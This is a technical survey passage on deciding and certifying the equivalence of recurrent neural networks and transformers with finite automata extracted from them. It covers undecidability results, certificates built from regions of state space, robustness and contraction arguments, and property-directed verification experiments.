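Bollig (2026) reaches the same conclusion more directly in *Verification of Neural Networks*. The network has rational weights, ReLU units and one sigmoid output, and it accepts a nonempty word if the output is at least 1/2. Its units hold the probabilities that a randomly moving automaton is in each of its states. For example, suppose an automaton has two states and starts in state 1. Reading α takes it from state 1 to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3, and reading β swaps the two states. If it accepts when the probability of state 1 is at least 1/2, it rejects α (1/3) and accepts αβ (2/3). The network can compute these probabilities exactly. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton of this kind, whether it accepts any word, so no algorithm can decide this for every such network either.

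So no algorithm can check, for every network, even the one-state DFA that rejects everything, which L* sometimes proposes first.

All these proofs concern ReLU networks. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the question open for sigmoid and tanh units, although they cite earlier work that extended the simulation of Turing machines to sigmoid units. Chen and colleagues suggest that LSTMs would behave the same way, but do not prove it.

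### Waiting for a counterexample

If a network and a DFA are not equivalent, a program that tests all words in order of length will eventually find a counterexample and stop. If they are equivalent, the program will run forever without establishing that no counterexample exists.

No algorithm can compute, from the network and the DFA, a length by which the first counterexample must appear if there is one. If one could, testing every word up to that length would decide equivalence, which is impossible. In the halting construction, the first difference appears when the machine halts. The maximum running time of a halting machine with n states grows faster than any computable function of n, while the number of units in the network grows only in proportion to n.

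Any sound proof method, even a systematic search through all possible proofs, must miss some networks that are equivalent to their DFAs. If a method eventually confirmed every true equivalence, we could run it alongside the search for counterexamples. One of the two would always stop, so together they would decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do.

The EXP-hardness result by Marzouk and de la Higuera for words of at most m symbols doesn't show that equivalence is hard to check on short words. The theorem measures running time against the length of the input, which gives m in binary, so a limit of one million takes up only 20 digits. With the proof's one-letter alphabet, there are just 1,000,001 words to test at that limit. With larger alphabets, the number of words soon makes testing them all difficult.

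### Real networks have finite precision

No real network uses exact arithmetic. Every symbol on the simulated stack takes two binary digits, so a stack of 1,000 symbols needs a number with 2,000 digits. If each value has a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states and is therefore a finite automaton. The same check of state pairs that works for two DFAs can then decide equivalence, at least in principle.

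*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D state values of k bits each corresponds to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. A small network with 100 values of 32 bits therefore gives 2³²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁶³. Many of these states may be unreachable, but nobody can list even a tiny fraction of them.

A program can search for a counterexample without storing every combination of network state and DFA state. While it follows one possible counterexample, it only needs to store the current network state, the current DFA state and the number of steps so far. By a standard argument about such searches, deciding equivalence at fixed precision therefore takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the DFA, though the time can still grow exponentially.

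Knowing the weights can be very useful for a particular network even if it doesn't lead to an efficient general method. Suppose a network's state is a 100-digit binary number that starts at 0, the network adds 1 for every symbol it reads, and it accepts when all the digits are 1. The shortest word it accepts has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 symbols, which would take about 40 trillion years to read at a billion symbols per second. The network rejects every shorter word, so testing those words can't distinguish it from a DFA that rejects everything. But anyone who recognises the counter in the update rule can see immediately that the two are not equivalent.

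Marzouk and de la Higuera prove one hardness result that still holds at finite precision. A network is *consistent* if the weights it assigns to all words add up to 1. Deciding whether a consistent network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some word up to a given length is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve many others that have no known fast algorithm. In the proof, a binary word assigns true or false to each of the n variables in a logical formula. The automaton picks one of the formula's clauses at random and gives the word extra weight if the assignment satisfies that clause. The largest difference from the network then shows whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

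The network in this proof is simple. It has two hidden units, needs only two bits per value, and gives every word a weight that depends only on the word's length. All the difficulty comes from the automaton and from the tiny differences between the two models. At the suggested precision, the largest possible difference is 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ for n variables, which is less than one in a hundred million when n is 20. With a fixed tolerance of 0.05, the search becomes easy because fewer than 20 prefixes of any given length can have a probability above 0.05 in either model, and a program can ignore the rest.

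### Do the theorems matter for trained networks?

These proofs use networks built to be difficult, and training on a small regular language is unlikely to produce a network that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine. Undecidability also means only that no algorithm works for every network in the family, so equivalence may still be provable for a particular one. For instance, the exact language of the fading network follows from its update rule. Programmers likewise routinely prove that particular programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program.

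This objection is largely right. It also corrects the idea that convergence isn't proof because equivalence is hard to decide. A check based on one sampled state per cell would not prove equivalence even if deciding equivalence were easy.

The theorems rule out a tool that decides equivalence for any exact-arithmetic network, always finishes and is never wrong. This matters because users rarely know in advance how complicated their network is, and ordinary training can produce complicated ones. Blair and Pollack's network N2 classified all its training strings correctly but appeared to accept a non-regular language. Bollig concludes that researchers need to find suitable restrictions or abstractions, and cites ongoing work that has produced positive results for recurrent networks.

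### Tolerances for probabilistic outputs

For networks that output probabilities, exact equivalence is usually too strict to be useful. If the automaton gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the network gives it 0.4999, the two are not equivalent, but the difference would rarely matter. Training almost never reproduces an automaton's numbers exactly, so an exact test would reject nearly every useful automaton.

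In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) extract weighted automata, whose states and transitions carry real numbers. They count a word as a counterexample only if the network's and automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05. To find counterexamples, their program uses regression to fit a function that maps the network's state vectors to the automaton's. It prioritizes extending words whose mapped states are far from those already examined, and stops extending a word once it has examined enough similar states.

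The program returns "Equivalent" when it has no candidates left, or when the most promising one has more than 20 symbols, the maximum length of the training words. Neither outcome proves that every word is within the tolerance. Without the length limit, the search may never end, because it can keep finding states unlike the earlier ones. In one set of experiments on LSTMs, one of the settings gave an average mean squared error of about 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02, on test words from the same distribution as the training words.

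A tolerance doesn't help much with counting. Okudono and colleagues trained a network to give balanced words with parentheses nested N deep the value 1 − (1/2)ᴺ, and unbalanced words the value 0. The extracted automata handled only one or two levels of nesting, depending on how thoroughly the program searched. The target values for balanced and unbalanced words with parentheses differ by at least 0.5, ten times the tolerance, so the tolerance doesn't cover the errors on deeper nesting.

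Allowing a tolerance does not make the problem decidable in general either. The weights in the network by Chen and colleagues either all stay below 0.12 or reach 0.25, so no algorithm can decide whether such a network stays within 0.2 of an automaton that gives every word weight 0. For consistent networks and automata, however, Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparison within a tolerance c is decidable with any computable activation function. A program adds up the weights of more and more words until the total reaches at least 1 − c in both models. No remaining word can then have a weight above c in either model, so the two weights for any such word differ by at most c.

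Chen and colleagues show that consistency is itself undecidable and give an example of a two-layer network that is inconsistent after training. A small maximum difference can also be a poor sign of similarity. For example, if two models each spread their probability evenly over 1,000 words but have no word in common, they describe completely different languages, yet the probabilities they assign to any word never differ by more than 0.001.

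### Transformers

Theorists usually study simplified transformers, and how hard these are to compare depends on the simplification. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that what transformers can compute depends critically on their depth, width, precision, positional encoding (how they represent the order of symbols) and input length.

Bergsträßer and colleagues assume *unique hard attention*, in which each position retrieves information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. They prove that deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be done with an exponential amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Deciding whether one such transformer accepts any word is equally hard, and so is deciding whether it is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects every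 word, since this is the same question.

The problem is hard because a transformer can check very large counters. Suppose a word consists of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on. At each block marker, the transformer can look back to the previous marker and check that the number has gone up by one. It can also look back to the last block with the same number, which lets it compare neighbouring rows of a long table. Such a table can record every step of a Turing machine's computation. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n can therefore accept some words but none shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and an equivalent DFA would need even more states.

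Results for other kinds of transformer vary widely:

| Attention and other assumptions | Precision | Deciding whether the transformer accepts any word |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | rational weights or fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention, looking only at earlier positions, with ties going to the leftmost | rational weights or fixed precision | solvable in nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) |
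| Mixture of soft and hard attention, any fixed-precision positional encoding | fixed | NEXP-hard |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, no positional encoding | finite but unbounded | undecidable |

Bergsträßer and colleagues attribute the third result to Sälzer and colleagues. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that two attention layers are enough for the last result, even without a mask to restrict which positions each position can look at. These transformers can check whether the numbers of different letters in a word satisfy a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem).

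According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), unique hard attention may be too restrictive an assumption. Transformers with unique hard attention accept exactly the star-free languages, a subclass of the regular languages, if each position can attend only to earlier ones. The even-length words over the single letter a form a regular language that is not star-free. A two-state DFA accepts this language but no such transformer does, so we can rule out equivalence with that DFA without running the transformer on any words.

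Bergsträßer and colleagues write that verification has progressed substantially for feed-forward networks, but transformers remain largely out of reach. Their hardness proof depends on large counters, so they suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters.

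## Which assumptions would make equivalence provable?

No algorithm decides equivalence for every network, but a proof for a particular network and DFA may be short. It can cover infinitely many words in finitely many steps because each step can apply to a whole region of the network's state space.

### One region for each DFA state

Take a network with initial vector h₀, update function g and output function f, together with a DFA. Suppose we can give each DFA state q a set C(q) of network states so that three conditions hold:

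- h₀ lies in the region of the DFA's initial state.
- For every DFA state q, every symbol x and *every* h in C(q), the vector g(h, x) lies in the region of q's successor on x.
- For every h in C(q), f(h) is the label of q (accept or reject).

The network and the DFA are then equivalent. The proof shows by induction on word length that after any word, the network state lies in the region of the DFA state that the word leads to. The first condition gives this for the empty word. Suppose it holds for a word w, which leads the DFA to q and the network to some h in C(q). By the second condition, reading a symbol x takes h into the region of q's successor, so the claim also holds for wx. It therefore holds for every word, and by the third condition the network and the DFA always give the same answer. A set of regions that meets all three conditions is called a *certificate*.

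*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) uses essentially these conditions to define when a network behaves like a finite-state machine. It also requires that the regions don't overlap. If the DFA is minimal, this follows from the other conditions. A network state in two regions would produce the same outputs as both DFA states on every continuation, so the two DFA states would be equivalent, and a minimal DFA has no two equivalent states.

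The extraction methods described earlier check the second condition for one sampled h per cell. A certificate needs it to hold for every h in C(q), including states that no word reaches. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text about discrete-time recurrent networks, points out that a region can contain uncountably many points, although finite words reach only countably many. The condition is therefore stricter than equivalence requires, but the number of checks depends only on the DFA, not on word length. A DFA with ten states and three symbols needs 30 transition checks, ten label checks and one check of the initial vector.

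### A network that does not forget

The fading network had the update h′ = tanh(0.9h + 6x) and rejected a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. Replacing 0.9 with 3 gives the *stable network*, h′ = tanh(3h + 6x), which also starts at −1 and accepts when h is greater than 0.1. To prove it equivalent to the two-state DFA for "contains a 1", we assign the interval [−1, −0.9] to the state "no 1 so far" and [0.9, 1] to the state "1 seen". Since tanh is increasing, we only need to calculate where the update maps the endpoints of each interval.

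| Region | Symbol | Range of 3h + 6x | Range of the next state | Region it must lie in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.9] | 0 | −3 to −2.7 | −0.9951 to −0.9910 | [−1, −0.9] |
| [−1, −0.9] | 1 | 3 to 3.3 | 0.9951 to 0.9973 | [0.9, 1] |
| [0.9, 1] | 0 | 2.7 to 3 | 0.9910 to 0.9951 | [0.9, 1] |
| [0.9, 1] | 1 | 8.7 to 9 | 0.99999994 to 0.99999997 | [0.9, 1] |

All four ranges lie inside the required regions. The initial state −1 is in the lower region, and the network rejects throughout that region and accepts throughout the upper one. The network and the DFA therefore agree on every word, even one with a single 1 followed by a billion 0s.

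If we extract an automaton from this network, L* queries the same words as it did for the fading network and receives the same answers. The check again runs ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11 and accepts the same two-state DFA, which is correct for this network. Convergence looks the same in both cases, apart from the values of the state vectors.

The cells from the extraction are not a certificate, even for the stable network. The first split falls at about −0.001, so the upper cell contains states such as 0.05, which the network rejects. A partition has to cover the whole state space, whereas a certificate can leave out states that the network never reaches, which here are those between −0.9 and 0.9.

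For the fading network, no choice of regions can certify the two-state DFA. The region for "1 seen" would have to contain the state after the word 1 and every state reached by reading more 0s, including states that the network rejects.

The fading network has a certificate for its correct 17-state DFA. From any state, reading a 1 takes h into [0.9999, 1]. We can use this interval as the region for "the last symbol was 1", and its images under one to fifteen 0s as the next fifteen regions. The last of these is close to 0.1056, still above the threshold. The region for the rejecting state is [−1, 0.096]. Reading a 0 keeps the network in that region, and reading a 1 takes it back to [0.9999, 1].

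### Equivalent pairs always have a certificate, in principle

If a network is equivalent to a minimal DFA, let C(q) be the set of network states reached by the words that lead the DFA to q. These sets meet all three conditions. But they don't help find a proof, because listing them means running the network on every word, and showing that f has the right value on them is the original equivalence problem.

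A useful certificate needs regions with a finite description that a program can check, such as boxes with rational endpoints. Some equivalent pairs have no such certificate, because no sound proof method can confirm every true equivalence.

A certificate that is correct for the mathematical network can fail for the program that implements it. For example, the toy network with the update (h + x)/2 and its threshold at 1/2 accepts exactly the words that end in 1. The intervals (0, 1/2] and (1/2, 1) certify this in exact arithmetic, but they touch at the threshold. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 52 zeros make h so small that adding 1 to it gives exactly 1. A following 1 then makes the state exactly 1/2, so the program rejects a word that ends in 1.

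If we widen the stable network's regions to [−1.09, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.09], the conditions still hold when an error of up to 0.09, far larger than rounding errors, disturbs the state after every step.

### Robustness to noise

A network is *robust* if its answers stay correct when bounded noise disturbs its state at every step. According to Carrasco and colleagues, Casey showed that a network that robustly performs a DFA's computation must organise its state space into disjoint closed sets with nonempty interiors, one for each DFA state. A robust network therefore always has a certificate made of solid regions with gaps between them. The toy network has no such certificate because its accepted states come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

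Casey's 1996 paper also claimed that noisy networks with finitely many units can perform only finite-state computations. The proof was technically incorrect, and Casey corrected it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen reached a similar conclusion for arbitrarily small noise.

Suppose a network's answers never change when noise shifts each coordinate of its state by up to η. If two words lead to states within η of each other, noise could turn one state into the other, so the two words must get the same answers on every continuation. A DFA can therefore send both words to the same state. In a bounded state space, only finitely many points can all be more than η apart from one another, so the DFA needs only finitely many states.

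With η = 0.09, the stable network needs at most 23 states. Testing requires a limit like this to prove equivalence. With a two-state hypothesis, agreement on all words of up to 23 symbols (about 16.8 million words) would be enough. But we know that η can be 0.09 only because we already have the certificate.

Robustness also makes it possible for an algorithm to find a certificate. The algorithm divides the state space into cells no wider than η and pairs the cell containing h₀ with the DFA's initial state. For each pair and each symbol, it calculates the image of the *whole* cell and pairs every cell that the image touches with the next DFA state. Each point in these cells is within η of a true image, so noise could have put the network there. Because the network is robust, its output there must still be correct. The number of cells is finite, so the algorithm terminates, and the cells paired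 with each DFA state form that state's region.

On the stable network, 20 cells of width 0.1 are enough. The search reaches only two of them, [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1], which are the regions in the table. On the fading network, the same search for the two-state DFA reaches the cell from 0 to 0.1 after a 1 and six 0s. The search fails because the network rejects everywhere in that cell. The network still accepts that string, but the search reaches the rejecting cell because the error from using whole cells builds up at each step.

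The search can be run without knowing whether the network is robust. If it ends without a conflict, it proves equivalence, and if it finds one, one can try narrower cells or look for a real counterexample. Robustness only guarantees that the search will succeed at some cell width. The difficulty is the number of cells. A network with 100 units has about 10¹³⁶ cells of width 0.09, and even the small fraction near its reachable states may be far too many to search.

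Trained networks often aren't robust either. Carrasco and colleagues write that in earlier experiments, the state vectors often formed clear clusters on words about as long as the training words, but on longer words the clusters blurred and eventually merged. The noise also has to be bounded. According to the same paper, Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise, which is occasionally very large, can't recognise all regular languages.

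### Contraction

An update is a *contraction* if reading the same symbol from any two states multiplies the distance between them by at most c, for some fixed c below 1. After k shared symbols, the distance is at most cᵏ times what it was, so the network gradually loses all information about older symbols. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proves that a network with small enough weights and a squashing activation function has a contractive update. A definite memory machine is a finite automaton whose state depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols.

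The fading network is a contraction with c = 0.9. Its states lie between −1 and 1, so any two are at most 2 apart, and after reading the same 50 symbols they are less than 0.0104 apart. The lowest state that it accepts is about 0.1056, and the highest reachable state that it rejects is about 0.0948, a gap of more than 0.0108. Two words with the same last 50 symbols must therefore get the same answer. The last 16 symbols are actually enough, so the general argument overestimates how many are needed, but it still proves that an equivalent DFA exists.

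This argument requires the gap around the threshold. The second toy network, with its threshold at 1/√2, halves the distance between states at every step, but no DFA is equivalent to it. Some of its states come arbitrarily close to the threshold, so a symbol read long ago can still change the verdict. Contraction guarantees that a finite automaton can approximate the network's state as closely as we like, but not that one can reproduce every accept-or-reject verdict.

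Contraction also excludes many simple languages. With such a gap, no contractive network can recognise "contains a 1" or decide whether a word has an even number of 1s, because in both cases the answer can depend on a symbol arbitrarily far back. The stable network can recognise "contains a 1" only because its update is not a contraction. Near h = 0, reading a 0 multiplies the distance between states by almost 3, which keeps the network's two regions separate. However, Hammer and Tiňo proved that networks with a fixed contraction factor can be learned from examples with PAC guarantees for any distribution, which is not true of recurrent networks in general.

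Tiňo and Hammer's *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that researchers can extract finite memory machines from networks with small initial weights before training. Such an automaton may describe the network well, but it gives no information about what the network has learned.

### Discrete states

If every unit can output only a few exact values, such as 0 or 1, cells can be made so small that each contains only one possible state. Following the transitions from that state then covers the whole cell, so Omlin and Giles's exploration gives an exact DFA if it finishes. A network with 100 binary units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but it may reach only a few of them.

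Exact steps are hard to train, because gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, therefore combined an ordinary recurrent network with a clustering method that quantises its states as learning progresses. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of states, and that inaccurate weights add noise to the true state. Wang and Niepert's state-regularised networks (2019) similarly move between a finite set of learned states. Both designs guarantee a finite number of states only if the network, when in use, snaps to a single state at every step rather than moving closer to one or blending several.

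*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) takes a less direct approach, using regularisation and noise in the activation function during training to push the units into an almost binary regime. The state vectors then form clusters that correspond to DFA states, and the clusters are robust when small perturbations push the network out of them. The paper concludes that the networks implement machines equivalent to the training languages. The experiments make this plausible for simple languages, but they test particular perturbations and can't cover every state near a cluster. The clusters do suggest where to look for a certificate, since one could draw a region around each cluster and check where the network maps it.

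Van Rossem and Saxe argue for equivalence in their parity network, whose states merged during training. They say that once the learned automaton is finite, training on all words of length up to the task automaton's size guarantees that the two automata are equivalent. But the argument treats very close states as identical, and the necessary word length also depends on the size of the *learned* automaton, which still had many redundant states before minimisation.

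### Networks built from automata

One can start with a DFA and build a network for which the proof is already known, instead of training a network and then trying to prove that it is finite-state. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses one neuron for each DFA state and one more to indicate whether the string is accepted. At any time, the neuron for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state neurons close to 0.

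Each weight applies to a combination of a state neuron and an input symbol. If the DFA goes from state j to state i on a symbol, the weight from neuron j to neuron i for that symbol is H. Every neuron also has a bias of −H/2. Neuron i therefore receives a total input of about H − H/2 = H/2 when the DFA enters state i, and −H/2 or less otherwise. With H = 10, the sigmoid function outputs about 0.993 in the first case and at most 0.007 in the second.

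Low signals, the outputs that should be 0, are never exactly 0, and they could add up over a long word. In Omlin and Giles's worst-case analysis with H = 8, low signals settle near 0.028 if each neuron receives two of them, but if each receives four, the signals grow until the network can no longer tell its states apart. Omlin and Giles prove that if H is large enough, every low signal stays below one fixed bound and every high signal above another, however long the word is. These bounds define a certificate, in which the region for q contains the vectors whose neuron for q is high and whose other state neurons are low.

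They tried the construction on a random DFA with 100 states and tested the network on 1,000 random words of 1,000 symbols. The network made no errors once H was above 6.3. This again shows agreement only on the tested words. The guarantee comes from the bounds, which usually require a larger H than the network needs in practice. Carrasco and colleagues later extended the approach to more kinds of networks and activation functions, including Elman networks, and aimed for weights small enough that training can still adjust them.

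More recent constructions cover other kinds of network:

- Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, represent finite-state machines exactly as linear state-space models. A linear update adds the effects of the state and the input, while an automaton's next state depends on the two jointly. So they encode the current state and the current symbol together as one input, which means that the input has to include the state that the model is supposed to keep track of.
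- Dhayalkar (2026), in *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata*, uses binary state vectors and neurons that act as AND or OR gates depending on their bias. The states are finite by construction, but n neurons can stand for an automaton with 2ⁿ states, so comparing the network with a DFA may still take very long.
- Dhayalkar (2025), in *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, simulates automata with random transitions. Here the network state is a probability distribution, and there can be infinitely many of those. If such a network accepts words above a cut-off probability, Bollig's undecidability argument applies to it, although it simulates a finite automaton exactly.

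A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may not find them. In experiments by Fishell and colleagues, state-space models trained from random weights needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning and still failed to learn the state structure. Models that started from a learned automaton converged two to five times faster. Further training changes the weights, though, so the original proof may no longer apply to the finished network. In Dhayalkar's experiments, by contrast, gradient descent recovered the correct automata, using architectures designed for that purpose.

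### Checking regions by machine

For an ordinarily trained network, somebody has to find the regions and check them. A reasonable first guess is a box around the network states recorded for each DFA state during extraction. The simplest check extends the one in the table for the stable network to many units. For each unit, a program calculates the smallest and largest possible input over the box and applies the activation function to both.

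These interval bounds are always safe but can be much too wide, because a box doesn't capture relationships between units. If two units always have the same value, between 0.8 and 1, then 5 times the first minus 5 times the second is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. Errors like this can make the computed image extend outside its region even though the network's actual values would stay inside.

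A constraint solver can be more precise. It searches for a state h in C(q) for which g(h, x) lies outside the region of the next DFA state. If the solver proves that no such h exists, the transition is certified. For ReLU networks the constraints are piecewise linear, so solvers can handle them exactly, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple feed-forward networks.

If the solver finds such an h, the DFA may still be right, because perhaps no word leads to h. One then has to shrink or reshape the region and try again. The extraction's own check has the opposite weakness, since only its rejections are certain. Running both on the same DFA can prove it right or wrong, but may do neither.

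*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents an automated method for a related kind of proof. An *invariant* is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. A certificate is an invariant of the network and the DFA running in parallel, namely that whenever the DFA is in q, the network is in C(q). Their method searches for simpler invariants, which bound each memory unit by a multiple of the number of steps taken so far.

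In one example, a ReLU unit adds each input to its stored value, and the inputs lie between −3 and 3. The stored value starts at 0 and grows by at most 3 per step, so it can't exceed 15 after five steps. To find such bounds, the program tries a growth rate and uses a solver to check whether the bound still holds after one more step. It loosens the bound if the check fails, and tightens it if the bound holds but is too weak to prove the desired property. The older method, *unrolling*, copies the network once for every step, so the problem grows with the length of the input.

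They tested their program on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. Each network had one or two recurrent layers, the only layers that store anything from step to step, with two, four or eight memory units per layer. The task was to prove that changing each input value by at most 0.01 could not make the network score its second-ranked speaker above its first. The program proved this for 1,919 of 2,850 queries, with a median time of 5.39 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive. On a smaller network run for 180 time steps, the program finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

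These results show that a solver can verify statements about a trained recurrent network, but they are far from certifying an extracted DFA. All but one of the queries covered at most 20 steps, and the exception covered 180. The proofs became less successful as the number of steps grew, because the bounds kept growing while the units' actual values usually did not. A certificate needs a separate set of bounds for each DFA state, and those bounds must hold for any number of steps. The networks also had at most 16 memory units in total, whereas Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks with up to 500 units per layer.

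Jacoby and colleagues also left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that LSTMs and Elman networks with ReLU units can easily implement counting, while GRUs and networks with squashing functions are strictly weaker. In their experiments, LSTMs learned to count. If an LSTM has learned an unlimited counter, there may be no equivalent DFA to certify, and even an unused counter could drift outside any bounded region.

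Some trained networks have been proved correct on every input sequence. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan et al., 2021) trained networks to be small as well as accurate, and the resulting networks were transparent enough for such proofs, including for counting languages such as aⁿbⁿ. The training objective is unusual, though, and the proofs compare the networks with their target languages, not with extracted automata.

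None of these works certifies an automaton extracted from an ordinarily trained LSTM, GRU or transformer. For an LSTM or GRU, the conditions for a certificate are clear, but it is hard to find regions and check them in hundreds of dimensions. An encoder-only transformer carries no state from one symbol to the next, so it would need a different kind of invariant, one that describes how its output changes when a word gets longer.

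## What can an extracted automaton be trusted for?

Without a certificate, an extracted automaton is an unproven model of its network. It can still be useful for finding errors, because if it suggests that the network mishandles a word, running the network once on that word will show whether it does. But no number of runs can prove that the network handles every word correctly, even if the automaton suggests that it does.

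### Faults can be confirmed, but proofs don't carry over

If an extracted automaton accepts a word that the network should reject, a user can check for the fault by running the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, the network has a real fault, however inaccurate the automaton is on other words. If the network rejects it, the automaton is wrong about the word, and L* can use it as a counterexample.

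*Black-box checking* automates this for any system that engineers can run but not inspect. As *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) describes it, a program learns a model of the system, searches the model for a violation of a specification, and runs any violation it finds on the system. This also tests the model, because a system equivalent to the model would show the same violation. The program runs this test before random tests, which are slower.

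A property proved for the extracted automaton can still fail for the network. For example, the two-state DFA for "contains a 1" satisfies the property "once a 1 has been seen, always accept", because both arrows out of its accepting state lead back to it. But the fading network, from which this DFA was extracted, rejects a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. Checking the property on the DFA doesn't reveal this failure, because the check finds no violating string to try on the network.

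### A one-sided guarantee is enough for safety

Many safety properties say that the network must never accept certain words. We can write the words it may accept as another DFA, the specification. The property then holds for the network if two conditions are met:

- The extracted automaton accepts at least everything that the network accepts.
- The specification allows everything that the extracted automaton accepts.

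The first condition is weaker than equivalence, since the automaton may also accept any number of words that the network rejects. A program can decide the second condition because it involves only two DFAs.

The two-state DFA meets the first condition for the fading network, because every word that the network accepts contains a 1. So it proves that the network never accepts a word without a 1, even though the two disagree on infinitely many words. It can't prove "once a 1 has been seen, always accept", because this property requires the network to accept certain words. To prove that, we would need an automaton that accepts only words that the network accepts.

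The first condition still needs a proof that covers all words. The regions of a certificate can provide one, and they have to meet fewer requirements than for equivalence, because only the labels of the DFA's rejecting states need checking. For the fading network, the region [−1, 0] works for the state "no 1 so far", and the whole range [−1, 1] works for "1 seen". In general, though, the one-sided question is also undecidable. If the specification forbids every word, the question is whether the network accepts any word at all.

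Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prefer one-sided specifications for another reason. A network can be equivalent to a DFA only if its language is regular, which they think may rarely be true in practice. Valid XML, for example, isn't a regular language. But for a fixed set of tags, a DFA can check that every opening tag is followed later by a closing tag of the same name, and we can ask whether a network that recognises XML ever accepts a document that fails this check.

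### Checking the property during extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method, *property-directed verification*, combines black-box checking with L*. Each time L* proposes a hypothesis, the method checks it against the specification. If the hypothesis accepts a word that the specification forbids, the method runs the network on that word. If the network also accepts the word, the method reports a violation. Otherwise, it returns the word to L* as a counterexample.

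If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden words, the program tests random words to see whether the network accepts any that the hypothesis rejects. It sends any such word back to L*. If it finds none, it returns "Property satisfied".

Checking the property can lead the program to words it would otherwise never try. Suppose we ask whether the fading network ever accepts a word that ends in sixteen 0s. The two-state DFA accepts such words, and the shortest is a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. The network rejects this word, so L* receives the counterexample that the short random tests missed. The original version of L* can build the correct 17-state DFA from this one word.

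A reported violation is always real. A result of "property satisfied" guarantees, with confidence 1 − γ, that a word drawn from the test distribution has probability less than ε of being a forbidden word that the network accepts. This is because the hypothesis rejects every forbidden word, including any that the network accepts. The random tests bound the probability of drawing a word that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

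To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and wrote 138 specifications. Each specification allowed the target language plus some extra words, so a network that had learned its target perfectly would have satisfied it. They compared three approaches, with ε and γ both set to 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per run:

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating word | Average number of membership queries |
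|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting first was by far the worst approach. It spent most of its effort on network behaviour unrelated to the property, and its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

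The table also shows that a network can violate its specification even when the property-directed method returns "Property satisfied". Random testing found violations of at least 13 specifications for which the property-directed method found none. If the average times cover all 138 runs, at most four property-directed runs can have reached the time limit, so at least nine must have returned "Property satisfied" for a network that violates its specification. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.05% of test words.

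The choice of test words also matters a great deal. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 300-second limit and three ways of generating words. Random words led to 94 violations, words generated from the current hypothesis to 109, and a search that favoured words on which the network's output was close to its threshold to only 30.

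### What a rough automaton can reveal

An automaton can help find faults even when it describes the network very badly. In another experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks to recognise possible chains of contact between people, using records of who met whom and when in seven settings, including a hospital and a school. The networks were about 99% accurate on test data. The specification ignored the times and required only that each person in a chain had met the next at some point.

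All seven networks violated the property. In each case, the property-directed method found a violating chain of two people, using a DFA with two states. Such a DFA can't describe a network that has learned hundreds of contacts, but it was enough to show that the networks accepted meetings that never happened. Random testing found violations about as quickly, but its chains averaged 13 people, which makes the errors harder to understand.

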